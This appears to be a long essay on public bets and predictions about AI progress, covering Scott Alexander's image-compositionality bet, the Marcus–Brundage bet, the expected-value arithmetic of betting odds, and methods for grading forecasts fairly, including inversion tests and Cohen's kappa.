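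Marcus had been making the same point about Imagen, a rival program that Google announced in May 2022 and credited with a deep understanding of language. He recalls in *Image generation* that Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but all four of its attempts at a horse riding an astronaut failed. This is a good test because the two prompts use the same words. A system that identifies only which things the prompt mentions, then draws them in their most likely arrangement, will put the astronaut on top both times.

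Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these problems within a few months. Vitor thought this naive. In his view, the failures showed that such systems lack "an actual internal world model", and he called solving the problem "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. He offered to bet on the disagreement and asked for suggestions for the terms.

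They agreed on five prompts. On 1 June 2025 they would generate ten pictures per prompt with the best image model then available, which Alexander would choose. A prompt counted as solved if at least one picture was correct in every detail. Alexander would win if the model solved three of the five. The loser would pay $100, and if they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

These terms are much narrower than what either man had said. Alexander had spoken of months but gave himself three years. Vitor had said the problem was as hard as human-level AI, but to win he needed the best model of 2025 to fail on at least three particular scenes.

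The terms also reward occasional success. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that three good pictures out of 50 could be enough. Suppose a model has the same chance q of drawing any of the scenes correctly on any attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a given prompt is then

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, the model has a 65% chance of solving each prompt, and Alexander wins the bet 77% of the time. If each picture has a 20% chance, he wins 99% of the time, even though four out of five of the model's pictures are wrong. So a win for Alexander would show that some model could sometimes get such scenes right, but not that it could do so reliably.

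### Three years of verdicts

Alexander announced his victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had solved none of the prompts, Google's Parti had solved two, and Imagen had solved three. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots, and he accepted its picture of a farmer because the robot was wearing a little hat.

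Many readers thought this was too generous. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of his staff grade the pictures, and the company published their votes. Nine of the ten accepted the best picture of a cat in a top hat. The ten split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rump was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. The company also asked staff who hadn't seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures. This was a useful check, because someone who has read the prompt looks for the bell. None of the published guesses mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Chen's team credited Alexander with one prompt out of five, and he withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

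Forecasters expected Scott Alexander to win his bet soon. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023 at 90%. Traders on prediction markets put it at 62%. In January 2024 Surge AI tested the two leading candidates and rejected both. Midjourney produced no correct picture in 50 attempts. DALL-E 3 solved two prompts and came close on the fox prompt, with one picture of the fox wearing lipstick but floating apart from the astronaut. Forecasts of 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so this miss alone doesn't show that the forecasters were careless. They also had to predict how strict Chen would be, which is a different skill from predicting progress in AI.

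Alexander also made a forecast about DALL-E 3 when he explained the bet on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022. He wrote that, going by past experience, OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 in a year or two, that it would be much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of these problems. He was right about the name and the timing, but by Chen's grading DALL-E 3 solved two of the five prompts. A scorer should therefore count this forecast as a miss, even though Alexander later won the bet.

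| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | No | No | No (0 of 10) | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes (9 of 10) | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Graders split | No (0 of 10) | Yes |
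| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox in lipstick | No | No | No (0 of 10) | Yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | No | Yes (2 of 10) | Yes |
| Prompts solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Who judged | Alexander | Chen's graders | Chen's graders | Alexander and Gwern |

In January 2024, eight of the ten pictures for the farmer prompt were wrong, but the prompt still counted as solved because the model had ten attempts.

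An image model had probably met the terms of the bet by December 2024. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user reported that Google's newer model had solved four of the five prompts with only four pictures for each. Alexander later credited it with three, which would still have been enough. He couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its full term.

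On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, which drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Alexander reported the result the next month in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern agreed that he had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers insisted that the ball was orange, but Alexander would have won without that scene. He also wrote that the strict graders had been right about the earlier models, which in hindsight had been "blundering about" and getting some scenes right by coincidence.

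Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to get around the models' limits, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander reported the complaint in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, admitted he had done this and apologised. His July post had said that he and Vitor "agreed" to let robots stand in for people, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint. The substitution didn't affect the final result, because by then the leading models would draw people. It could have mattered in 2022 if Vitor had accepted Alexander's first claim of victory.

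### The motte and the bailey

Marcus replied the day after Alexander's announcement with *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won the bet on its terms, but accused him of a motte-and-bailey argument. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this manoeuvre in 2005 after a kind of medieval castle, whose defenders retreat under attack from a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend (the bailey) to a cramped tower on a mound (the motte). Someone who argues this way proves a modest claim, the motte, and then carries on as if they had proved the bold claim they wanted to make, the bailey.

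Marcus accuses Alexander of a motte-and-bailey, in which the easily defended claim is that AI can now draw five particular scenes and the bolder one is that AI has mastered composition in images. The charge is partly fair, because Alexander's July post opens by describing the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The terms don't mention mastery, and in September 2022 he had explicitly declined to claim it for Imagen. Someone who read only the opening would overestimate what he had won.

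But he soon retreats from the stronger claim. Near the end of the same post, he shows a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong. He asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He grants that a smart human could follow an arbitrarily complicated prompt, and guesses that the model fails the way a person does when trying to remember a long instruction they heard once.

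He also makes a bolder claim, that every time people have said AI could never do something without real understanding, AI has gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. The five pictures are one instance, and he reports no systematic search for others.

Marcus also says he stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it "a stupid bet", since developers can always gather extra training examples for a known set of prompts. This is a common worry about published test items, and the bet had no held-out prompts. But there is some evidence against it here. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did about as well on other prompts of similar difficulty. One of his readers asked for a horse riding a cowboy and for a new arrangement of coloured blocks, and the model produced both. Marcus himself reports that it correctly showed a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball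 resting on it.

The horse-and-astronaut prompt also counts against the worry that companies routinely patch the examples their critics make famous. It was the best-known of these examples and had been notorious for three years by June 2025, so Google had good reason to train on it. Yet when Marcus tried it on Imagen 4, the model failed four times out of four.

### Harder pictures

Marcus's main evidence was a new set of failures, which he says took him less than an hour to find. In one prompt he asked GPT-4o for five figures in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model failed four times running. In the first picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

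A long prompt like this is hard even for a model that is fairly good at each part. If it gets each figure right 80% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 33% of the time and has about a 20% chance of failing four times in a row. So the failures show that GPT-4o was unreliable on crowded scenes, but not that it had no grasp of how the parts of a phrase fit together. Marcus could fairly object to the word "master", since a person with a pencil would draw the right number of heads every time.

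Some of the other failures may not be about language. Image models of that period nearly always drew clocks at ten past ten, because advertisements usually show them that way. The reader who tried the horse and the cowboy asked the chatbot to draw a watch showing 3:20 as a diagram in code instead of a picture. The watch was still wrong, but the accompanying text made clear that 3:20 was the intended time. That reader concluded that the model had understood the request but couldn't draw it, which would make the clock poor evidence about composition.

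*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) measures the trend better, because it repeats a fixed set of prompts and reports successes as well as failures. Davis gave ChatGPT three tries at each of 17 prompts and explained what was wrong after each incorrect picture. It failed on 11 prompts in November 2024 and on four in July 2025, when it also failed on one new prompt. By then it could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge. It still couldn't draw an aeroplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own, and it didn't seem to have learned that a bicycle chain forms a loop. Davis called the improvement very substantial, and he is Marcus's regular co-author, so he is unlikely to have been lenient.

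OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison posted a picture that somebody had made with it from a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. According to Willison (2026), the picture shows all four in the right order, but the astronaut has grasping toes and the model added a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". One picture doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but it does show that image models aren't limited to putting the usual rider on the usual mount, since nobody has photographed this arrangement.

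The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that within 12 hours the model led the Image Arena leaderboard by a record 242 points. If the leaderboard uses the usual Elo scale, voters would prefer the model's picture to the runner-up's about four times in five. They might be voting for beauty as much as for accuracy, so the lead is weak evidence about composition.

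In 2022, Alexander predicted that "simple scaling and normal progress" would be enough to win the bet, but almost any advance counts as normal progress. Some of his readers believed that GPT-4o had improved mainly because OpenAI had built image generation into the language model itself, and its successor reasons before it generates an image. Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning. The images don't refute that claim, because the bet didn't specify how the winning model had to work.

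Marcus also cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new grid. He used them in an argument about composition because some of the puzzles combine several rules. This was a good point in July 2025. Chollet and colleagues had reported in "ARC-AGI-2" that May that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the test's organisers, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Marcus hadn't predicted that the scores would stay low, so this doesn't count as a miss, but he can no longer use the low scores as evidence. The puzzles test reasoning about grids, so the new score doesn't prove that OpenAI's image model could draw his five figures on a stage.

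He did predict that people will still easily find counterexamples like his at the end of 2027, because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". The date hasn't arrived, and the forecast needs a definition of "easy", which his own account suggests. He found half a dozen clear failures, obvious even to a teenager, in under an hour. Somebody could repeat the search for an hour in December 2027 with the best model then available and record every prompt, including those the model answered correctly.

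Even if Marcus's prediction comes true, that won't show that his explanation is correct. His position, too, has a motte (people can still find prompts that fail) and a bailey (those prompts fail because of something language models can never overcome). Several of the failures he and Davis collected have since disappeared, so a failure in 2027 could also disappear in a later model.

### Ten tasks at ten to one

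The bet between Marcus and Brundage is about AI in general. Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

Four of the tasks resemble ones on Marcus's 2022 list: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning written proofs into a form a computer can check. The others are writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases and, with little or no human help, producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific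 discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Because Brundage needs eight, he can't win unless AI does at least one of the prize-worthy tasks, even if it does all seven of the others. An early commenter thought this gave Marcus a good deal, since very few humans could manage any of the three.

A panel of judges will decide the bet, and Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members. The judges have broad discretion, and may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will also consider whether a task was technically feasible at modest cost, for which Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task nobody has done can therefore count as done if the judges think somebody could have done it. This prevents Brundage from losing because no company saw any profit in a task such as writing obituaries, but it requires the judges to decide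 whether an attempt nobody made would have succeeded.

The two men clarified several terms after agreeing on the bet. The obituaries have to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. The proof task changed most, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Davis, who had framed it. The judges would now draw 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and use only proofs that rest on results already in the libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or within a set number of pages of them. Nobody had yet set the page limit. Marcus called the change a softening, and it does remove the hardest papers, but the system must succeed on all 20. A system that handles 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of passing, and one that handles 99% fails almost one time in five.

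### What the odds say about belief

The ten-to-one odds don't show that Marcus thought he had only a small chance of winning, although people often read betting odds as a statement of what both sides believe. At those odds, he would expect to make money if he put his chance of winning anywhere above one in eleven.

Let p be the probability that AI will do at least eight of the tasks. Brundage gains $2,000 if it does and loses $20,000 if it doesn't, so on average he comes out ahead only if

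2,000 × p − 20,000 × (1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be greater than 20,000 / 22,000. That is 20/22, or about 91%, and it is the break-even probability. More generally, a person who risks an amount a to win an amount b needs a probability above a / (a + b).

| Probability that AI does eight or more | Brundage's average result | Marcus's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$17,800 | +$17,800 |
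| 50% | −$9,000 | +$9,000 |
| 91% (break-even) | about $0 | about $0 |
| 95% | +$900 | −$900 |

If Brundage cared only about the money, his acceptance implies that he put the probability above 91%. If the ten tasks were equally hard and independent, he would need about an 89% chance on each, including the Nobel-worthy discovery. But a system that can do one task is more likely to manage the others, so he could be less confident about some of them and still hold his view.

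Marcus's acceptance implies only that he put Brundage's chance of winning below 91%. He would have been right to take these terms whether he thought the chance was 90% or 1%. Marcus later added a note to the bet saying that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's own beliefs from them. Similarly, the even stakes of the picture bet show only that Alexander put his own chance of winning above 50% and Vitor put it below.

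Marcus's forecasts are a better guide to what he thinks than the odds are. *2025 in AI predictions*, a retrospective collection, records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

In an early reading from January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his side of the bet would lose $16,260 on average.

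Brundage and Marcus both promised to give away their stakes whoever wins, so neither can save money by winning. The winner instead chooses where the combined $22,000 goes. If Brundage would have given his $20,000 to charity anyway, the break-even point is still 91%, because he swaps a certain choice over $20,000 for a chance p of a choice over $22,000. But he may not much mind if Marcus picks the charity, and he may value the publicity for his views. Either would make it reasonable for him to accept the bet with a lower probability in mind. They described the pledge as true to the spirit of the bet, which was to add concrete predictions to a public debate. It serves that purpose, but it also makes the 91% a less reliable measure of what Brundage believed.

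### The count in late 2026

In September 2026, Marcus put the number of the ten tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero" (Marcus 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). He was answering Musk's latest forecast and didn't go through the tasks one by one. He is also one of the two parties to the bet, and the panel won't rule until after the end of 2027.

A count of zero completed tasks is hard to defend on an ordinary reading of the tasks, given what AI can already do with novels and proofs. Marcus can still point to the strict wording. A model that is wrong about one novel in fifty might not be "reliable", and nobody has announced a score of 20 out of 20 on the agreed kind of paper. A scorer should therefore record that the bet is open and that one side counts about zero tasks as completed.

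The prize-worthy tasks may well decide the bet. OpenAI's mathematical result of May 2026 would have established a human mathematician's reputation, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task calls for "paradigm-shifting" scientific discoveries. If AI manages the seven other tasks and the judges accept mathematics, Brundage could win without a Pulitzer-worthy book or an Oscar-worthy screenplay. If they don't accept it, he needs them to approve such a book or screenplay, or a discovery in another science.

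### What losing would mean

Vitor's concession to Alexander settled whether an image model could draw at least three of five scenes by June 2025, but not whether image models have an internal world model. Vitor could now keep his original premise that the scenes require a world model and say that the new models must have acquired one, or he could drop that premise and say that the scenes never required one. The terms he signed don't specify which he should do.

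Alexander, who won the bet, thinks that AI is still matching patterns, that the patterns have become deeper, and that people do much the same. So he and a sceptic can both still call the model a pattern-matcher, but the sceptic can no longer argue that it can't draw a fox in lipstick because it only matches patterns.

The bet is also a poor test of the phrase "stochastic parrot". Alexander used the phrase in 2025 to summarize his critics' earlier view, but it doesn't appear in the objection he quotes from Vitor. The failed prediction should therefore be recorded as Vitor's, under the claim about world models.

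Marcus and Brundage did better on this point. They wrote into the bet that success on eight of the tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so if Marcus loses, he has already agreed to much of what that result means. They didn't specify what a failure would show, and it might not show much. AI could do seven tasks flawlessly and be more capable than nearly any human, but Brundage would still lose the bet if it fell short on novels, screenplays and Nobel-worthy discoveries.

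Anna and Ben could bet on the forty-guest seating plan and each add a sentence to the terms. Anna might write, "If the model succeeds, I'll stop saying that a system trained to complete text can't plan, though I'll still doubt that it knows what a feud is." Ben might write, "If it fails, I'll stop telling people that asking for an expert planner gets them an expert's plan." Each would be agreeing to give up a specific inference, so the result would bear on how they use their metaphors even if they bet no money.

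## Judging whether a prediction came true

Unlike bets, which usually have a judge, most predictions about language models have no one appointed to decide whether they came true. Whoever cares enough looks back later and decides, and two people can grade the same list of predictions very differently.

In March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions for that year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he graded them himself and found all seven "pretty much right on the money", though he said there might need to be a caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, to critique this perfect score, and Habryka gave him 3.25 out of 7.

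| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 1 | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 1 | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | Companies competed hard on price, though the term is vague |
| Very little moat for anyone (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors) | 1 | 0.8 | The same companies stayed in front, but one could argue either way |
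| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | Plainly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 | Companies took up AI about as fast as any technology in US history |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 1 | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made enormous profits, and few companies shared them |
| Total | 7 | 3.25 | |

Most of these items are about business, so they have little bearing on whether a language model is autocomplete. But they make a good example of grading, because everyone involved could look up what happened in 2024, and Marcus and Habryka still disagreed, mainly about what the predictions meant.

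### Three disputed items

The items on advances, adoption and profits account for 2.9 of the 3.75 points between the two scores.

Habryka thought that reasoning models were the biggest advance in years, and that the prediction wasn't limited to products the public could use. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick, that practically everybody had thought it was imminent, and that it never came. He did take a risk, since in January 2024 traders on one prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would be out before 2025. But he also wrote "no massive advance", and a model with a different name could be a massive advance. As one commenter pointed out, the prediction would have failed on Marcus's yardstick if OpenAI had simply called one of its reasoning models GPT-5. The commenter thought half credit would be reasonable, which seems right, since GPT-5 didn't come out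 but there was arguably a massive advance.

Another commenter suggested wording that would have avoided the problem. Marcus could have predicted that more training of the original kind would not produce a 2024 release as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-3. That prediction would have been fairly clearly correct, though the commenter added that few people they knew would have disputed it beforehand.

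The dispute about "modest lasting corporate adoption" is partly about grammar. Habryka took it to mean adoption that is both modest and lasting, but he conceded that Marcus could have meant adoption that lasts only modestly. Marcus replied that many companies had tried AI, but that a trial isn't adoption, and several commenters agreed. It was also too early to tell what would last, and Habryka said that this part could wait a year or two.

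In judging the prediction about profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Marcus accused him of inventing his own definition. At least one commenter thought Marcus had obviously meant the companies that make the models. But Marcus wrote in his own review that most of those companies had lost money so far, so the prediction of modest profits looks doubtful under either definition.

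Marcus called the grading uncharitable and biased. One commenter, surprised to be taking Marcus's side, agreed with him about almost every item. Habryka conceded that a score of 4 would be defensible but said 5 would be a stretch. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement came from different expectations rather than bias. Marcus remembered that only about two models were at GPT-4's level when he made his forecast, and that people were surprised to hear there would be seven or more. People in Habryka's circles already expected dozens. So Marcus wanted credit for guessing higher than the people around him, while Habryka thought the guess was too low. How surprising a prediction was should affect how much credit it earns, but not whether it is judged to have come true.

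A pseudonymous blogger, lhl, also graded the first four items, giving them 1, 0, ½ and ½. The total of 2 is close to Habryka's 2.15 for the same four, but the two graders agreed on only one item, the massive advance. lhl accepted "7–10" as broadly right and gave price wars only half a point because prices had fallen steadily, without the frenzy of a real price war.

### The inversion test

Habryka graded the items with an inversion test. He wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two fitted 2024 better. This helps with vague predictions, because a reader who sees only "price wars" will think of price cuts and agree, whereas adding the opposite, "AI companies did not have to keep cutting prices to compete", makes them also consider the companies that kept charging a lot.

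The test works only if the second statement negates the first. For corporate adoption, Habryka's inversion was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in US history. If adoption were brisk but not among the fastest, neither statement would be true. He also rewrote his inversion for the item on advances after a commenter asked whether it should simply be "There was a massive advance".

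Two predictions can also sound like opposites and both come true. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated", and Marcus offered to bet against him. Marcus, quoted by Nieman Lab, complained that Suleyman's definition allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. A model wrong 15% of the time would satisfy that definition, and Marcus could still say that nobody had found a robust solution.

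Suppose Anna predicts that a model will struggle to seat 40 guests, and the model puts 37 of them at suitable tables. "It struggled" and "It didn't struggle" seem about equally good descriptions of this result. The inversion test can't show which is right, but it does show that Anna needed to give a number.

### Larger gradings

Seven items are too few to tell us much about anyone's foresight, but several people have graded longer lists. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with about ten predictions, which its authors grade a year later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has also graded his own predictions, and the programmer Dan Luu checked Kurzweil's list in a 2022 review of well-known futurists. In 2026, Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a popular newsletter attacking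 the AI industry. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, has the largest collection, covering 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts.

| Predictions | Who graded them | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | Its authors | 33 hits, 13 partials, 23 misses | The authors judge their own work |
| Kurzweil's predictions | Kurzweil | 127 of 147 right (86%) | He judges his own work, and counts some late arrivals |
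| The list behind Kurzweil's figure | Luu | 7% right | One person's judgement |
| Zitron's predictions | Luu, from a list made by ChatGPT | Roughly everything wrong | Luu knew the author and the outcomes, and chose what to leave out |
| 2,218 claims by Marcus | Claude and ChatGPT | More right than wrong | No recorded evidence for individual verdicts |

The two figures for Kurzweil, 86% and 7%, disagree the most. His 127 successes include 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those he would still have 78%, so leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from how generously each man read the predictions.

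Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised a better check in 2013 by asking volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had published in 1999. Their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which did worse. The lists overlap only in part, so the volunteers' results don't prove either Kurzweil or Luu wrong. But they suggest that a group of outsiders is likely to give grades between a forecaster's own and those of his sternest critic.

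### Near misses and late arrivals

People can grade their own forecasts honestly. In the review where he gave himself full marks, Marcus also wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" about whether investors would keep funding OpenAI. The State of AI Report never edits a prediction after publishing it, and it prints a reason with every verdict so that readers can object.

Their verdict of "partial" still leaves the score open to interpretation. They use it when a forecast was right about the direction but failed one of its specific conditions, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was responsible. Taken literally, a forecast that fails one of its conditions is wrong. The report's overall score is 48% if partials count for nothing, 57% if they count as half, and 67% if they count in full. For the ten forecasts published in 2025, with two hits and five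 partials, the same three choices give 20%, 45% and 70%.

Even a prediction scored as fully correct can be debatable. The State of AI Report had predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. The Japanese company Sakana AI then produced one that scored high enough in review for a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference, but withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The report counts this prediction as a success. Someone who takes "accepted" to mean that the paper appeared at the workshop would say the prediction didn't come true, while someone interested in what AI can do would say the withdrawal makes no difference. Both readings are reasonable, and the authors could have chosen one when they wrote the prediction.

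Predictions that come true late are also hard to judge. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The authors marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They still counted it as a miss, arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

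Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everybody, including himself, had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were a little too optimistic. He adds that anyone who read their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. That adjustment helps in interpreting executives' forecasts, but a scorer can't apply it to their record, because it gives them up to three times as long as they predicted. It is better to record the miss and note how late the event was.

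### Choosing what to grade

Luu's review of Zitron's predictions shows how much depends on which ones are included. Luu asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed some predictions that ChatGPT had misread and those that nothing could disprove.

Some of the remaining misses are clear. Zitron wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more items from Luu's review. Zitron thought that the coding company Cursor was dying and couldn't plausibly sell for $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to pop by the middle of 2026.

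Another case shows why a scorer has to go back to the original words. A critic on Reddit said Zitron had wrongly predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read Zitron's original post and found he had predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct. Luu still left it out of his review because a company that spends more than it earns has to do one or the other, which made the prediction close to a tautology.

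It is fair to discard correct predictions for being too easy, since including a thousand of them would make anyone look accurate. But a grader who does this should be just as willing to discard wrong predictions as exaggeration, and it is hard to be even-handed after seeing the outcomes. The grader can avoid this problem by writing the exclusion rule beforehand and publishing the discarded predictions with their verdicts, so that readers can put them back and see whether the result changes.

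Luu says that reading a long run of bad reasoning makes him careless, and that his review almost certainly contains errors. A reader found one, where Luu had taken a prediction to be about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu thinks a team of people should grade the predictions independently, but doubts that anyone would want to put in the effort.

### Forecasts and descriptions

Some of Marcus's collected claims are not predictions. Goldblatt describes all 2,218 as testable, but a commenter in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces found statements in the data such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." That is a sensible complaint about a picture, but nobody could score it as a forecast.

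Each record in the data has fields for the claim's type and time horizon. The commenters quote two records in full. One, labeled "descriptive", concerns the limits of partly self-driving cars. The other, labeled "causal", is the claim that Tesla's product names mislead customers and may cause deaths. The time horizon is empty in both, and Claude marked both as supported. Anyone scoring Marcus as a forecaster would first have to remove claims like these.

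Including statements about the present when scoring forecasts can change the conclusion. Suppose a critic makes 1,600 statements about the present, of which 75% are true, and 400 forecasts, of which 25% come true. Then 1,300 of the 2,000 claims are right, or 65%, so the critic is "more right than wrong" even though three out of four forecasts failed.

Goldblatt reports that the AI systems found 57% of Marcus's 120 claims about hallucinations supported by the evidence and 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble contradicted by it. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that the crash might still come. If Marcus gave no date, they are right that the lack of a crash by March 2026 doesn't contradict him, but it doesn't count in his favor either. Another commenter suggested linking the claims into chains, so that a true claim about a model's mistakes would count for less if Marcus had used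 it to support a false one about the industry's collapse.

Recht (2026) would object to much of this grading. In *The Reverent in the Right*, he argues that critics of technology offer diagnoses rather than forecasts, and he recommends several essays from before GPT-2 whose criticisms he thinks still hold. A scorer should leave such diagnoses out of the forecasting total, along with metaphors that people use only to interpret. But Recht also praises critics who "correctly call out inevitable outcomes", and a scorer can check whether those outcomes happened.

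### A fairer way to grade

The scorer should write the resolution criteria before looking up what happened. With old predictions about AI, the scorer usually already knows roughly what happened, so it helps to split the work between two people. One sees only the prediction, its date and the surrounding text, and writes down what would make it true. The other then looks up the facts. For "7–10 GPT-4 level models", the first person would have to decide which tests a model must match GPT-4 on, whether three models from one company count as three, and whether 11 is a miss. They can decide all of this without knowing that there turned out to be more than 20.

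The people judging the predictions shouldn't know who made them. The scorer can remove names and mix in predictions by other people, including some who expected the opposite. This won't always work, since many readers would recognise Marcus's phrasing, but it should make grading by reputation harder.

The scorer can also give half the graders the original prediction, such as "There will be little moat for anyone", and the other half its opposite. If most graders in both groups call their version true, the wording is loose enough to fit opposite outcomes.

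Several people from both camps should grade each prediction. Marcus and Habryka each graded alone, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between their grades was personal. With three sceptics, three enthusiasts and a few people who don't much care, a scorer can see whether verdicts depend on the facts or on the grader's camp. If all the sceptics mark an item true and all the enthusiasts mark it false, the scorer should examine the item's wording rather than take a majority vote, which would only show which camp had more people on the panel.

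Graders also need a verdict of "ambiguous" for when they know the facts but the prediction's wording allows both answers, and "too early" for when the outcome can't be known yet, such as lasting adoption at the end of the first year. Without these verdicts, they have to guess, and they will tend to favor the answer they already lean toward. The scorer should report the number of ambiguous items instead of dropping them, because dropping them would reward people for being vague.

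Finally, the scorer should grade the whole list twice, once on the strictest reasonable reading of each item and once on the most generous. Only one of Marcus's seven predictions, the one about hallucinations, comes out true on every reading that somebody in the dispute proposed. One commenter, for example, denied that there had been a price war because a ChatGPT subscription still cost $20 a month. But every prediction comes out true on at least one reading, so the strict score is 1 out of 7 and the generous score is 7 out of 7. The score therefore depends almost entirely on who interprets the list.

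### Measuring agreement between graders

Graders can agree by luck, especially if they mark most things true. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that allows for this, now known as Cohen's kappa. Suppose that Anna's friend Chloe and Ben's friend Dev each mark the same 50 predictions true or false:

| | Dev: true | Dev: false |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe: true | 25 | 5 |
| Chloe: false | 10 | 10 |

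They agree on 35 of the 50, or 70%. But Chloe marks 60% of the predictions true and Dev marks 70% true. If they had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would both have said "true" 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time and both "false" 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. They would therefore have agreed on 54% without reading a word. Kappa compares their agreement with this figure:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

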